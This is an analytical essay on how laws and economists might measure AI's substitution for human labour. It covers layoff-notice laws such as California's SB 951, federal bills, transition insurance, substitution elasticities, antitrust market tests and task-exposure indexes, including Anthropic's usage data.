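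During 2026, California's legislature revised how closely job losses must be linked to AI for its layoff notice law to apply. The first version of the bill, SB 951, covered job losses "caused in whole or primarily" by AI or other automated technology. It required 90 days' notice once 25 workers, or 25 per cent of the workforce if that was fewer, were affected, according to the law firm Ogletree. By June the bill covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers within 30 days that were "caused in whole" by the technology, according to an attorney's analysis for Reuters (2026). The version that passed applies when a mass layoff, relocation or termination "results substantially from the use" of the technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect in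 July 2027. It leaves the existing size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

These differences in wording could decide many cases. Suppose a company lays off 60 people after installing AI, and would have laid off 20 of them anyway because sales were falling. The June version would not apply, because AI did not cause the layoff "in whole". The first version would apply, because AI was the primary cause, accounting for 40 of the 60 jobs, and the enacted version presumably would too. If AI accounted for only 15 of the 60, the first version would not apply, the employer would have to answer yes to New York's question, and lawyers could argue about whether 15 is substantial. In each case the employer would have to estimate how many people it would have dismissed without AI, the same kind of judgement that trade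 assistance investigators had to make.

Connecticut's law, in force since October, also addresses AI in layoff notices. It covers staff reductions "connected to" AI deployment or other technological changes, a looser standard than California's. It might cover a company that bought an AI system and later cut staff for another reason.

Congress is considering similar duties. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training, and some require no evidence of substitution. The AI Workforce Training Act, for example, would give companies a tax credit of 30 per cent of their AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee a year. GovAI considers it uncertain whether layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI or workers at risk reliably identified.

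The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is the most ambitious of the six on measurement. Large companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department every quarter. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* explains that they would count layoffs, new hires, retraining and unfilled positions that were "substantially" due to AI. Including new hires is sensible because, if a bank lays off 300 clerks because of AI and hires 50 people to run the system, the reports would show both figures. But they would not include any jobs that the bank's customers or rivals created or cut as a result.

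According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor". A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, uses the same phrase and would make employers disclose such layoffs in their federal WARN notices, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. The draft also provides for a study of an AI version of adjustment assistance, which suggests that some legislators still see the old trade programme as a model.

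### Losses that notices miss

A publisher that stops commissioning covers from freelancers and a design studio that stops hiring juniors lay nobody off, so neither has a layoff notice to file. A California Legislature committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 951 includes a definition of "technological cessation in hiring", which was meant to cover cases like the design studio's. The law as enacted applies only to mass layoffs, relocations and terminations.

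New York's legislature has passed a bill that would reach further, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). The annual reports could reveal a hiring freeze, but the 50-employee threshold would exclude many small publishers and design studios.

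New York also forbids state agencies from using AI in ways that displace workers or affect existing collective bargaining agreements, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*. Responsibility for displacement is easier to settle here because the state both employs the workers and buys the AI. Someone would still have to decide whether an agency that leaves a retiring clerk's post empty has displaced a worker.

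Official statistics can't yet fill these gaps. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) finds that federal surveys often record AI adoption as a yes or no and do not connect it to what happened to a firm's workers. She concludes that the data cannot show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market. One Senate bill defines another source, statistics pooled across many users or accounts that identify no person, household or employer. These would protect privacy and could help researchers, but because they identify no employer, they could not show that a particular one had replaced anyone.

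### Insurance for displaced workers

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes insurance to protect workers from labour-market disruption caused by AI. The choice of insured event is crucial in any such scheme. It could be the loss of a job for any reason, or only the loss of a job to AI.

A policy that covers layoffs whatever their cause is much easier to administer than one that covers only jobs lost to AI. Wage insurance, an existing form of the broader policy, pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. If someone's salary falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the policy covers half the gap, it pays $7,500 a year. The insurer needs proof of the layoff and wage records from both jobs. If the policy covered only jobs lost to AI, the insurer would also need the former employer's reasons, and New York's layoff notices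 suggest that employers may not supply them. The narrower policy would pay fewer claims, but some of the saving would go on investigating and disputing claims.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill that uses both approaches. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes longer unemployment benefits during downturns, and a separate Transition Wages programme to help workers displaced by AI while they retrain. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), unemployment benefits would double to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Labour statisticians already publish that rate, but to run Transition Wages, officials would have to decide whether AI caused each applicant's job loss. Wyden would also create a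 jobseeker's allowance that covers gig workers, which could help an illustrator with no employer more than any of the layoff laws.

### Unemployment rates or proof of replacement

The measures that depend on a reported number compare as follows.

| Measure | Status | What it measures | Who reports it | Which question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act: main tax | House bill | Token value or AI revenue, with a rate tied to U-4 unemployment | AI companies; federal statisticians | None directly |
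| AI Tax and Work Protection Act: open-weight models | House bill | Whether a company used the model to cut workforce costs | Probably the company | Does the company choose AI instead of people? |
| New York layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | Whether technology contributed to layoffs | Employers | Did workers lose jobs as a result? |
| California SB 951 | Takes effect July 2027 | Whether layoffs result substantially from AI or automation | Employers | Did workers lose jobs as a result? |
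| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bills in both houses | Layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled posts due to AI | Large companies and federal agencies | Did workers lose jobs as a result, and did others gain them? |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed; unsigned in early September 2026 | Effects of AI on hiring and business practices | Businesses with more than 50 employees | Do employers choose AI, and do workers lose out? |
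| Wyden's longer benefits | Draft bill | A jump in the jobless rate | Federal statisticians | None directly |
| Wyden's Transition Wages | Draft bill | Whether AI displaced the worker | Probably the worker or former employer | Did this worker lose a job as a result? |

None of these measures depends on whether AI could do the job, although some legislators want better evidence about that. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a proposal to spend $7 million on prizes for ways to measure how far AI can automate or augment tasks and occupations, with the stated purpose of improving forecasts.

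The strongest argument for using the unemployment rate is that statisticians already publish it monthly. No single employer or AI company can do much to change it, and it can trigger a response without further investigation. According to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*, Senator Brian Schatz has proposed an automatic government response once the rate exceeds 5.5 per cent for two consecutive quarters. Waiting for two quarters reduces the risk of acting on a temporary rise, but people could be out of work for six months or more before help arrives. Under Casar's sliding rate, the tax would increase gradually as unemployment rises above 5 per cent, so a small error in the statistic would make only a small difference to what companies pay.

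The unemployment rate is a poor measure of substitution, however, because it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI and can stay flat while AI does a lot of damage to one occupation. In a labour force of 170 million, roughly the size of America's, 30,000 illustrators could become unemployed and the rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. Statisticians publish the rate to one decimal place, so the change would probably be invisible. Many of the illustrators would not even count as unemployed, because they would still have some commissions. Casar's choice of U-4 does not help, since it adds people who have given up looking for work but not those who have too little of it. His bill would separately fund the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report on lower pay and shorter hours, but those reports would not change the tax rate.

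How much the cause of job losses matters depends on what the money is for. The unemployment rate is a good trigger for creating jobs, and Equitable Growth's idea of ignoring the cause of a job loss suits general support for workers. The case for charging AI companies more is weaker when a recession caused the job losses, though a legislature might still decide that the companies can afford it. Compensating people harmed by AI still requires some direct evidence that AI caused the harm.

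A legislature could also base the trigger on a figure for a single trade. For example, a fund for illustrators might start paying when total spending on commissioned covers falls by 30 per cent over two years. This test would detect a loss that the national rate does not show, and officials could apply it without investigating individual publishers. They would still not know how much of the fall was due to AI and how much to stock images or weak book sales. That uncertainty may be acceptable if the whole industry pays into the fund.

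## Economic measures of substitution

To separate the effect of AI on spending from other causes, economists study how buyers respond when a price changes.

### Elasticities and diversion ratios

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, concerns a producer who combines two inputs. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs used when their relative price changes by one per cent:

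σ = % change in (AI use ÷ human work) ÷ % change in (price of human work ÷ price of AI)

Suppose a design studio uses 200 generated images for every 100 hours of illustrators' time, a ratio of 2. Illustrators then become 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI, and the studio moves to a ratio of 2.4, which is 20 per cent higher. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. If σ were zero, the studio would need the two inputs in fixed proportions. When an input gets cheaper, its share of the studio's costs rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

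The cross-price elasticity concerns buyers choosing between finished products:

Cross-price elasticity = % change in commissioned covers bought ÷ % change in the price of AI covers

If AI covers get 20 per cent cheaper and publishers commission 900 human-made covers instead of 1,000, the cross-price elasticity is −10 ÷ −20 = 0.5. A positive figure means the products are substitutes, and a negative one means they are complements.

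The diversion ratio is the share of one product's lost sales that goes to a particular rival:

Diversion ratio = sales gained by the rival ÷ sales lost by the first product

Suppose book illustrators raise their fees and lose 100 commissions. Publishers use AI images for 30 of the books, stock photographs for 50 and plain lettering for the other 20. The diversion ratio from illustrators to AI is 30 per cent.

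An illustrator who wants compensation needs the ratio in the opposite direction, the share of AI covers that would have been commissions if AI had not been available. The publisher that expanded from thirty novels a year to forty made twenty-five AI covers, fifteen of which replaced commissions, so the ratio is 60 per cent. The two ratios can differ widely, because AI could take most of the work that illustrators lose even if most AI images replace no commission.

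### When cheaper AI creates work for people

Illustrators may not lose work even if σ is high, because cheaper AI also lowers the price of the finished cover, and publishers may then want more covers. *Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard rule that combines the two effects.

For example, a studio might spend 20 per cent of its costs on AI and the rest on people, with a σ of 2. If the price of AI falls by 30 per cent and the studio keeps making the same number of covers, the ratio of AI to human work rises by about 60 per cent. People account for four times as much of the cost as AI, so replacing 1 per cent of the human work takes about 4 per cent more AI. Human work therefore falls by about 12 per cent and AI use rises by about 48 per cent. The 12 per cent cut in human work is the substitution effect, which equals AI's cost share times σ times the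 price fall.

The studio's costs have also dropped by 20 per cent of 30 per cent, or 6 per cent. If competition forces it to pass on the saving, publishers will order more covers. How many more depends on η, the size of the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise for each one per cent fall in price. If η is 1.2, orders rise by about 7 per cent, which makes up for part of the 12 per cent cut, and human work falls by about 5 per cent overall. If η is 3, orders rise by 18 per cent and human work increases by about 6 per cent. With s standing for AI's cost share, the rule is:

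% change in human work ≈ s(σ − η) × % change in the price of AI

The studio replaces people with AI equally readily in both cases. Even a court that knew σ exactly could not tell whether illustrators had gained or lost without also estimating η.

The rule assumes that competition passes savings on to buyers, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that illustrators' pay stays the same. If illustrators accept lower fees to keep their commissions, some of the loss will be in their pay rather than in the amount of work. The rule is exact only for small price changes. If σ and η stay constant, a full calculation for the 30 per cent fall gives a 6 per cent loss in the first case and a 9 per cent gain in the second.

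*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Imas, gives a simpler threshold, which is η = 1. In its example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until new technology lets each of them make ten. If customers want about as many calculators as before, the firm dismisses nine workers. If η is above 1, it hires. The threshold is 1 because wages are the only cost in this example, so all the money customers spend goes to workers. When the firm also pays for AI and σ is above 1, the AI vendor takes a growing share of that money, and sales have to grow faster to prevent dismissals.

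OpenAI has tried to estimate η across the whole economy. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) used the company's GPT-5.4 model to estimate how much more of the output of each of some 900 occupations people would buy, over two to three years, if the price fell by 10 per cent. Estimated demand was among the most elastic for graphic designers and software developers, and among the least elastic for firefighters. Richmond calls the figures rough indicators but considers them largely consistent with published research. For teachers, however, the model's estimates are 0.3 to 0.45, while the study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72.

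The estimates run from about 0 to 1.8. If σ were 2 everywhere, as in the studio, cheaper AI would reduce human work in every occupation on the list, including graphic design. If σ were 1, designers and developers would gain work. The forecast for a trade can therefore be growth or decline depending on σ, which OpenAI did not estimate.

### Tasks and weak links

The rule treats human work as a single input, but an illustrator does several different tasks. Economists now generally handle this with a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a firm assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose the artwork for a cover takes 16 hours at $50 an hour, or $800, and a generator plus someone to check the result costs $40. The firm automates the artwork and keeps paying the illustrator to talk to the editor.

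In this model, automation displaces workers from the tasks machines take over. It also lowers costs, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, and firms may create new tasks that people do better than machines. Total demand for labour can therefore rise or fall, and a count of automated tasks would measure only the displacement.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, add an assumption about how tasks fit together. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes. Between tasks the elasticity of substitution is well below 1, and they set it at 0.3. For a list of tasks with outputs Y₁, Y₂ and so on, total output is

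Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. When it is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the sum. If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

Before AI could do the artwork, a cover took an illustrator twenty hours, including four hours of discussions with the editor that AI could not handle. Even if the artwork took no time at all, each cover would still need those discussions, so an illustrator could finish at most five covers in twenty hours. Publishers would have to want five times as many covers to keep every illustrator busy. Weak links, the tasks that AI cannot do, can therefore preserve an occupation while most of the people in it lose their work.

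Jones and Tonetti support their assumption with the history of computers. Chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. Falling prices outweighed growing use, as expected when the elasticity is below 1. This is good evidence about machines that took over a limited set of tasks, but weaker evidence about AI, which may take over the tasks that used to be the bottleneck. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) does not dispute that bottlenecks matter, but it cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite them if automation spreads quickly enough.

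Automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable. Imas explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the quality of the finished work is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole. Suppose a designer divides twenty hours equally between four tasks and AI takes over one of them. She now has a third more time for each of the other three, and if quality rises in line with time, their combined contribution is 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, or about 2.4 times what it was. The final product improves if AI does its task more than about 42 per cent as well as she did. A firm might therefore adopt AI that is much worse than the designer at that task, and pay her more.

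This protection can end abruptly. Imas notes that firms have the strongest incentive to automate when only one human task is left, because they can then save the whole salary. A reader commenting on the essay infers that such workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost their jobs. A trigger based on job losses or falling pay would give no warning in that case. It would also not distinguish jobs with many tasks, such as management consulting, from jobs with few, such as long-haul trucking. Imas thinks people should worry more about the jobs with few tasks.

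*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. It found that demand for labour fell in the more exposed tasks, but fell less for workers whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, presumably because they could move their time to others. Most of that period came before generative AI, which can do a wider range of tasks and so may leave workers fewer other tasks to move to.

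The effect on workers also depends on which tasks are automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that computers changed over about four decades. Software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and arithmetic, so fewer people were qualified for what remained. Their wages rose by 39 per cent and their employment fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, software took over the difficult parts, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. More people could now do the job, and employment rose by 175 per cent while wages fell by 13 per cent. A legal trigger based on job losses would have helped only the accounting clerks, and one based on falling pay would have helped only the inventory clerks.

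### The cellophane case and the 5 per cent test

Courts have used evidence of substitution to decide competition cases for decades. In 1947 the US government sued the chemical company du Pont for monopolising cellophane. Du Pont made almost 75 per cent of the cellophane sold in the country, but cellophane made up only 17.9 per cent of flexible packaging, measured by surface area. In its 1956 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court looked at whether buyers could use other materials for the same purposes and at the cross-elasticity of demand between them. It concluded that cellophane competed with waxed paper, foil and other wrappings, and that du Pont had no monopoly.

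The overall figure averaged over large differences between customers. Cellophane supplied less than 7 per cent of the wrapping for bakery products but 75 to 80 per cent of the wrapping for cigarettes. AI could similarly hold most of the market for self-published thriller covers and very little of the market for literary fiction covers, in which case its share of all covers would not accurately describe either market.

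The dissenting judges in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Co* (Cetient) thought the price history contradicted the majority. They wrote that du Pont cut the price of plain cellophane by 84 per cent between 1924 and 1932, while the price of glassine, a rival wrapping, did not change. If customers had been ready to switch, the makers of glassine would have had to cut their prices too. An AI company could similarly argue that its images do not substitute for illustrators' work if generated images became almost free and illustrators' fees held steady. However, fees could also hold steady because the cheaper illustrators had left the trade, so a court would need to know the number of commissions as well as the fees.

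Officials now usually define a market by imagining that one company controls every product in it and asking whether that company could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise, typically 5 per cent. The Justice Department has traced the basic idea to the cellophane decision. Its paper *The 1982 Merger Guidelines And The Ascent Of The Hypothetical Monopolist Paradigm* mentions an early treatise that described a 1 per cent rise as too slight, 5 per cent as probably enough and 10 per cent as clearly enough.

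Suppose publishers commission 1,000 covers a year at $1,000 each, and each costs $600 to produce. An agency that represented every illustrator would earn $400 a cover. If it raised the fee to $1,050, it would earn $450 a cover and could lose up to 111 commissions without being worse off. The merger guidelines call this the critical loss. If officials predict that the agency would lose only 60 commissions, the rise is profitable and commissioned covers are a market of their own. If they predict a loss of 200, competition from other products makes the rise unprofitable, so officials add the closest product, perhaps stock images, and repeat the test.

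The result depends heavily on the starting price. Suppose cellophane would have cost 10 cents a sheet in a competitive market and du Pont charged 20. At 20 cents, many customers might be about to switch to waxed paper, so a further rise would lose money. An official would then make the cellophane error, concluding that waxed paper competes closely with cellophane when du Pont had already raised the price as far as it profitably could. To avoid this error, U.S. Department of Justice officials assessing whether a company is dominant may start from the price that would probably prevail with more competition.

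Even practitioners who like the test do not claim it is very precise. In *Market Mayhem*, Jacobson credits it with making market definition more consistent over several decades, but thinks the exercise is never close to precise.

### Why AI prices break the tests

With AI, the starting price causes the opposite error. If a generated image costs 4 cents, a 5 per cent rise is a fifth of a cent, and no publisher would go back to a $1,000 illustrator over that. The test would put AI images in a market of their own, even if every publisher had stopped commissioning covers the year before. Running the test on illustrators can also mislead, because the publishers most willing to use AI leave first. The remaining customers include those that ban it, and they would probably accept a 5 per cent rise. Commissioned covers could therefore look safest from AI after illustrators had lost most of their work.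 Officials could start from the fees and volumes before AI, but they would then have to estimate how publishers would have behaved under conditions that no longer exist.

Very low prices also distort elasticities. If a publisher pays $0.04 to generate a cover image and an employee on $40 an hour spends half an hour choosing and correcting it, the cover costs $20.04. Halving the generator's price lowers that by 0.1 per cent, so commissions to illustrators would hardly change. Dividing that change by the 50 per cent price cut would give a cross-price elasticity close to zero, which might be mistaken for evidence that AI and illustrators barely compete.

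The labour demand rule also fails when prices collapse. Suppose the price of AI falls by 99 per cent in the studio where σ is 2 and η is 1.2. The rule holds AI's share of the studio's costs at 20 per cent and gives a 16 per cent fall in human work. If σ and η stay the same, the full calculation gives a 91 per cent fall, because AI's share of costs rises to about 96 per cent. Nobody could be confident that σ and η would stay the same over such a large change, so neither number is a good forecast.

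Cross-price elasticity cannot be calculated when a tool's quality changes but its price does not, because the formula divides by the change in price. For example, a generator might cost $20 a month in two successive years but draw hands badly in the first and well in the second, leading publishers to switch to it. Statisticians treat improvements in computers as price cuts, and they could do the same for AI, but someone would have to decide how much better the new images were. Alternatively, officials could test a fall in quality instead of a rise in price, as the merger guidelines allow. A survey could ask publishers whether they would return to illustrators if generated images took an extra hour to correct.

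Economists also have few AI price changes to study. A supermarket chain may charge different prices in different towns, which lets researchers compare shoppers who are otherwise alike. AI developers usually offer everyone the same price list and change it on a single date, so if people receive fewer commissions after a price cut, the cause could equally be a bad year for publishing. A developer could solve this by offering a discount to randomly chosen customers and tracking what they commissioned from people, but it has little reason to publish a result that might be used against it in court. According to The Argument, Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time.

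### Published estimates

Most published estimates concern older kinds of capital, such as machinery and buildings. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the average elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent papers that give ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Hamermesh's older survey, *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, found that a 1 per cent rise in wages reduces labour use by 0.15 to 0.5 per cent if output stays the same. By Angrist's formula, this corresponds to a σ between about 0.4 and 1.4 if labour receives 65 per cent of income.

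These figures would reverse the studio's result. With a σ of 0.5 and an η of 1.2, a 30 per cent fall in the price of AI would increase human work by about 4 per cent, whereas a σ of 2 would reduce it by about 5 per cent. But there is no good reason to think publishers replace illustrators with image generators as slowly as factories replace workers with machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) acknowledges that the usual estimates were not made for AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that an elasticity for the whole economy may differ substantially from the one for a firm or sector, which is what matters for predicting the effect on workers.

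Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, derive the elasticity of substitution between labour and one kind of AI, computer vision. They measured experimentally how much computing power it takes to adapt a vision model to a new task at a given accuracy. They then used language models to rate how complex each visual task in the economy is and how much error it tolerates, and matched the results to the number of US firms using computer vision in 2023. The elasticity starts above 1 and falls below 1 as computing gets cheaper and automation spreads, so labour's share of income falls at first and later recovers.

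This is a projection from a model, not a measurement of firms replacing people, and some of its results have changed between drafts. In a March 2026 draft, Lashkari and colleagues attributed roughly three-quarters of the variation in where AI has the advantage to the scale of the task. In the May version, they attributed about 63 per cent to it. The direction of the change in the elasticity is more useful than any particular value. If that direction is right, a legislature that wrote an elasticity into law would be using a number that automation itself makes obsolete. Real wages also rise throughout the projection, so a tax triggered by labour's falling share of income could take effect while workers were getting better off.

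*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) varies the elasticity between labour and AI from 1.5 to 10 because the right value is unknown. Better AI raises wages when the elasticity is below 1 divided by capital's share of income and lowers them when it is above. This threshold would be about 3 if capital received a third of income. The comparison is the same as that of σ with η, except that the relevant demand is for what workers and AI produce together rather than for covers. According to the paper, the evidence supports only elasticities below the threshold. That is only mildly reassuring for illustrators, since the average elasticity for the whole economy could be well below 3 while the elasticity for cover art was far above it.

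Estimates for particular trades would be more useful, and researchers have begun to produce them from company accounts. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), for example, uses firms' spending to estimate the rate at which AI replaces online contract workers, a group that includes many freelance illustrators.

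## Task exposure scores and records of AI use

Company accounts can show firms moving their spending from freelancers to AI, but only in trades where the accounts record both. To compare illustrators with accountants, nurses and hundreds of other occupations, researchers usually use descriptions of each job to calculate a task exposure score, which estimates how far AI could do, or speed up, the tasks that make up the occupation. The scores are cheap to produce and cover the whole economy, which makes them attractive to policymakers. The AI company Cohere (2026) found that the best-known set appears in government reports, think tank briefs and US Senate proposals.

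### How an illustrator gets a score

Most researchers start with O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that lists the tasks in 923 occupations. A person or a language model decides whether each task meets a rule, for example that AI could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The researcher then averages these yes-or-no ratings for each occupation, weighting each task by its importance, to get the occupation's exposure score.

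The table gives a simplified example of an illustrator with four tasks and invented ratings. A task scores 1 if a chatbot meets the rule by itself, 0.5 if it would also need other software, and 0 if it would not meet the rule even with that software.

| Task | Weight | Rating, chatbots only | Rating, image generators included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw sketches and finished art | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Discuss the cover with the editor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
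| Research the book's setting | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Write to clients and promote her work | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted score | | 33% | 50% |

With chatbots only, the illustrator's exposure score is 33 per cent, because the research and the letters contribute 0.5 each out of a total weight of 3. Image generators raise the score to 50 per cent by adding 0.5 for the art. A researcher who assumed that publishers had already adopted the extra software would rate the art at 1 and get 67 per cent. The illustrator does the same work in all three cases, and nobody has checked whether publishers still commission her.

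The US Bureau of Labor Statistics combines five indexes into one official classification in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), and notes that most of them focus on language and leave out image and video generation. An illustrator could therefore look less exposed to AI than a copywriter only because the raters did not consider image generators.

### The main indexes

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Experts judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and a statistical model extended their answers to the rest. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) says this method substantially overestimated the risk because it ignored the variety of tasks within an occupation.

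In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated a task as exposed if a language model of the GPT-4 era, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes at the same quality. About 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed. GPT-4's ratings of the same tasks matched the human ratings 66 per cent of the time.

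Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked nine areas of AI to 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension, and scored each occupation by the abilities it needs. Michael Webb compared job tasks with the text of patents.

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, applied the task method worldwide. In its 2023 index, 5.5 per cent of employment in high-income countries was open to automation, compared with only 0.4 per cent in low-income countries. In the 2025 edition, one worker in four was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent of employment was in the most exposed group.

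Henseke and colleagues built their UK index from workers' own ratings of how important up to 44 activities were in their jobs, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate how likely AI was to save at least 25 per cent of the time spent on each activity, beyond what existing tools already save. A task that AI shortens from ten hours to seven is exposed under this rule but not under Eloundou's. Henseke and colleagues accept that their cut-off is arbitrary.

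In 2023–24 the average UK job scored 0.40 on this index, and 13 per cent of jobs scored 0.5 or more. IT professionals had the highest average, at 0.52, and packers and bottlers the lowest, at 0.12. Taken literally, the average score implies that AI could save between 6 and 13 per cent of working time. The same ratings also produce the much more dramatic figure that 94 per cent of jobs have some exposure.

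Two indexes from 2026 also account for what might stop a firm from using AI. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) splits O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller units. "Diagnose and repair heating systems", for example, becomes reasoning that AI can help with and a physical repair that it cannot do. Language models rated each unit separately for the judgement it requires, the physical handling it involves and the rules that restrict AI. Tasks that pass all three tests take up 40.2 per cent of US working time. Professional standards, regulation or the need for a morally responsible human block AI from a further 19.6 per cent.

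*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* scores 2,087 work activities for feasibility and for the cost of failure. It caps the scores of activities with serious legal risk and gives zero to any activity where failure could injure or kill someone. The risk ratings came from four AI models. On the 34 test activities where the models disagreed most, experts in law and management gave an average risk of 2.86 out of 5, while the models gave 2.51. The study kept the models' ratings, rounded them to whole numbers and applied the cap from 4 upward. An activity that the models rated 3.3 would round to 3 and not be capped, but adding the 0.35 difference between the two averages would bring it to 3.65, which rounds to 4 and would be capped.

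### What people ask Claude to do

AI companies can observe use directly. Anthropic samples conversations with its model Claude for its Economic Index, matches the work in them to O*NET tasks, and assigns each task to the occupation that typically performs it. The company cannot be sure what job the user has. When a marketing assistant asks Claude for a novel's back-cover text, the company assigns the task to writers.

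Anthropic also separates automation from augmentation, in which the user and the AI work together. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classes a conversation as automated if the user gives little or no input beyond the request, such as "translate this document", or only sends back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email.

The balance between automation and augmentation has shifted back and forth. In early 2025, 57 per cent of use was augmentation. By August, automation had overtaken it on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, but Anthropic found augmentation ahead again in November. Augmentation made up 52 per cent of conversations that month and 53 per cent in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A legal duty that applied whenever automation exceeded augmentation would have taken effect in August and lapsed by November. Among businesses that connect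 Claude to their own software, automation fell sharply between November and February, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Such a change could switch a legal duty on or off even if nobody worked differently.

The product also affects the result. In the June report, the median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. A copywriter who lost the assignment would lose the same income in both cases.

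Anthropic classifies AI use as augmentation or automation according to how the user works with the AI, so the categories don't show what happened to anyone outside the conversation. If a publisher's employee spends an afternoon working with Claude on a press release that a freelancer used to write, Anthropic may record augmentation even though the freelancer has lost a fee. Use recorded as automation can also help people, as when an illustrator tells Claude to draft all her invoices and has more time to draw.

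Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users comes closer to measuring substitution. Twenty-seven per cent reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, which is direct evidence that some users consider Claude a replacement for paid services. However, the survey did not follow up with the people who would have provided those services. The respondents were also unusual, as about 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of the US workforce, and only 12 per cent were women.

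### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined task exposure scores with records of AI use in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper for Anthropic. Their measure, observed exposure, counts the tasks that a language model could theoretically speed up and that people already do with Claude. It gives more weight to automated use and to tasks that take up more of the job.

*Labor market impacts* found a large gap between AI's potential and its use. In computing and mathematics, 94 per cent of tasks were theoretically feasible, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers had 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, had no coverage.

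Observed exposure is better evidence of substitution than a list of what AI could do, because someone has used AI for the task. However, it covers only one company's customers. A publisher that makes its covers with Midjourney does not appear in Anthropic's records, so the score could badly understate how much AI is used in illustration. Respondents to Anthropic's survey generally thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implied, but less than the theoretical scores implied. Anthropic thinks one reason their estimates were higher than observed exposure is that its survey disproportionately reaches people who use AI more.

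Anthropic has also tried weighting each task by how often Claude succeeds at it, which brings the measure closer to functional substitutability. It found Claude proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Success rates would matter to a publisher deciding whether to replace someone, because a tool that people often try is still a poor substitute if it often fails.

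### How far the scores disagree

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale compared seven leading AI exposure indexes. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that the indexes agreed least about the most exposed occupations, which a law would be most likely to single out.

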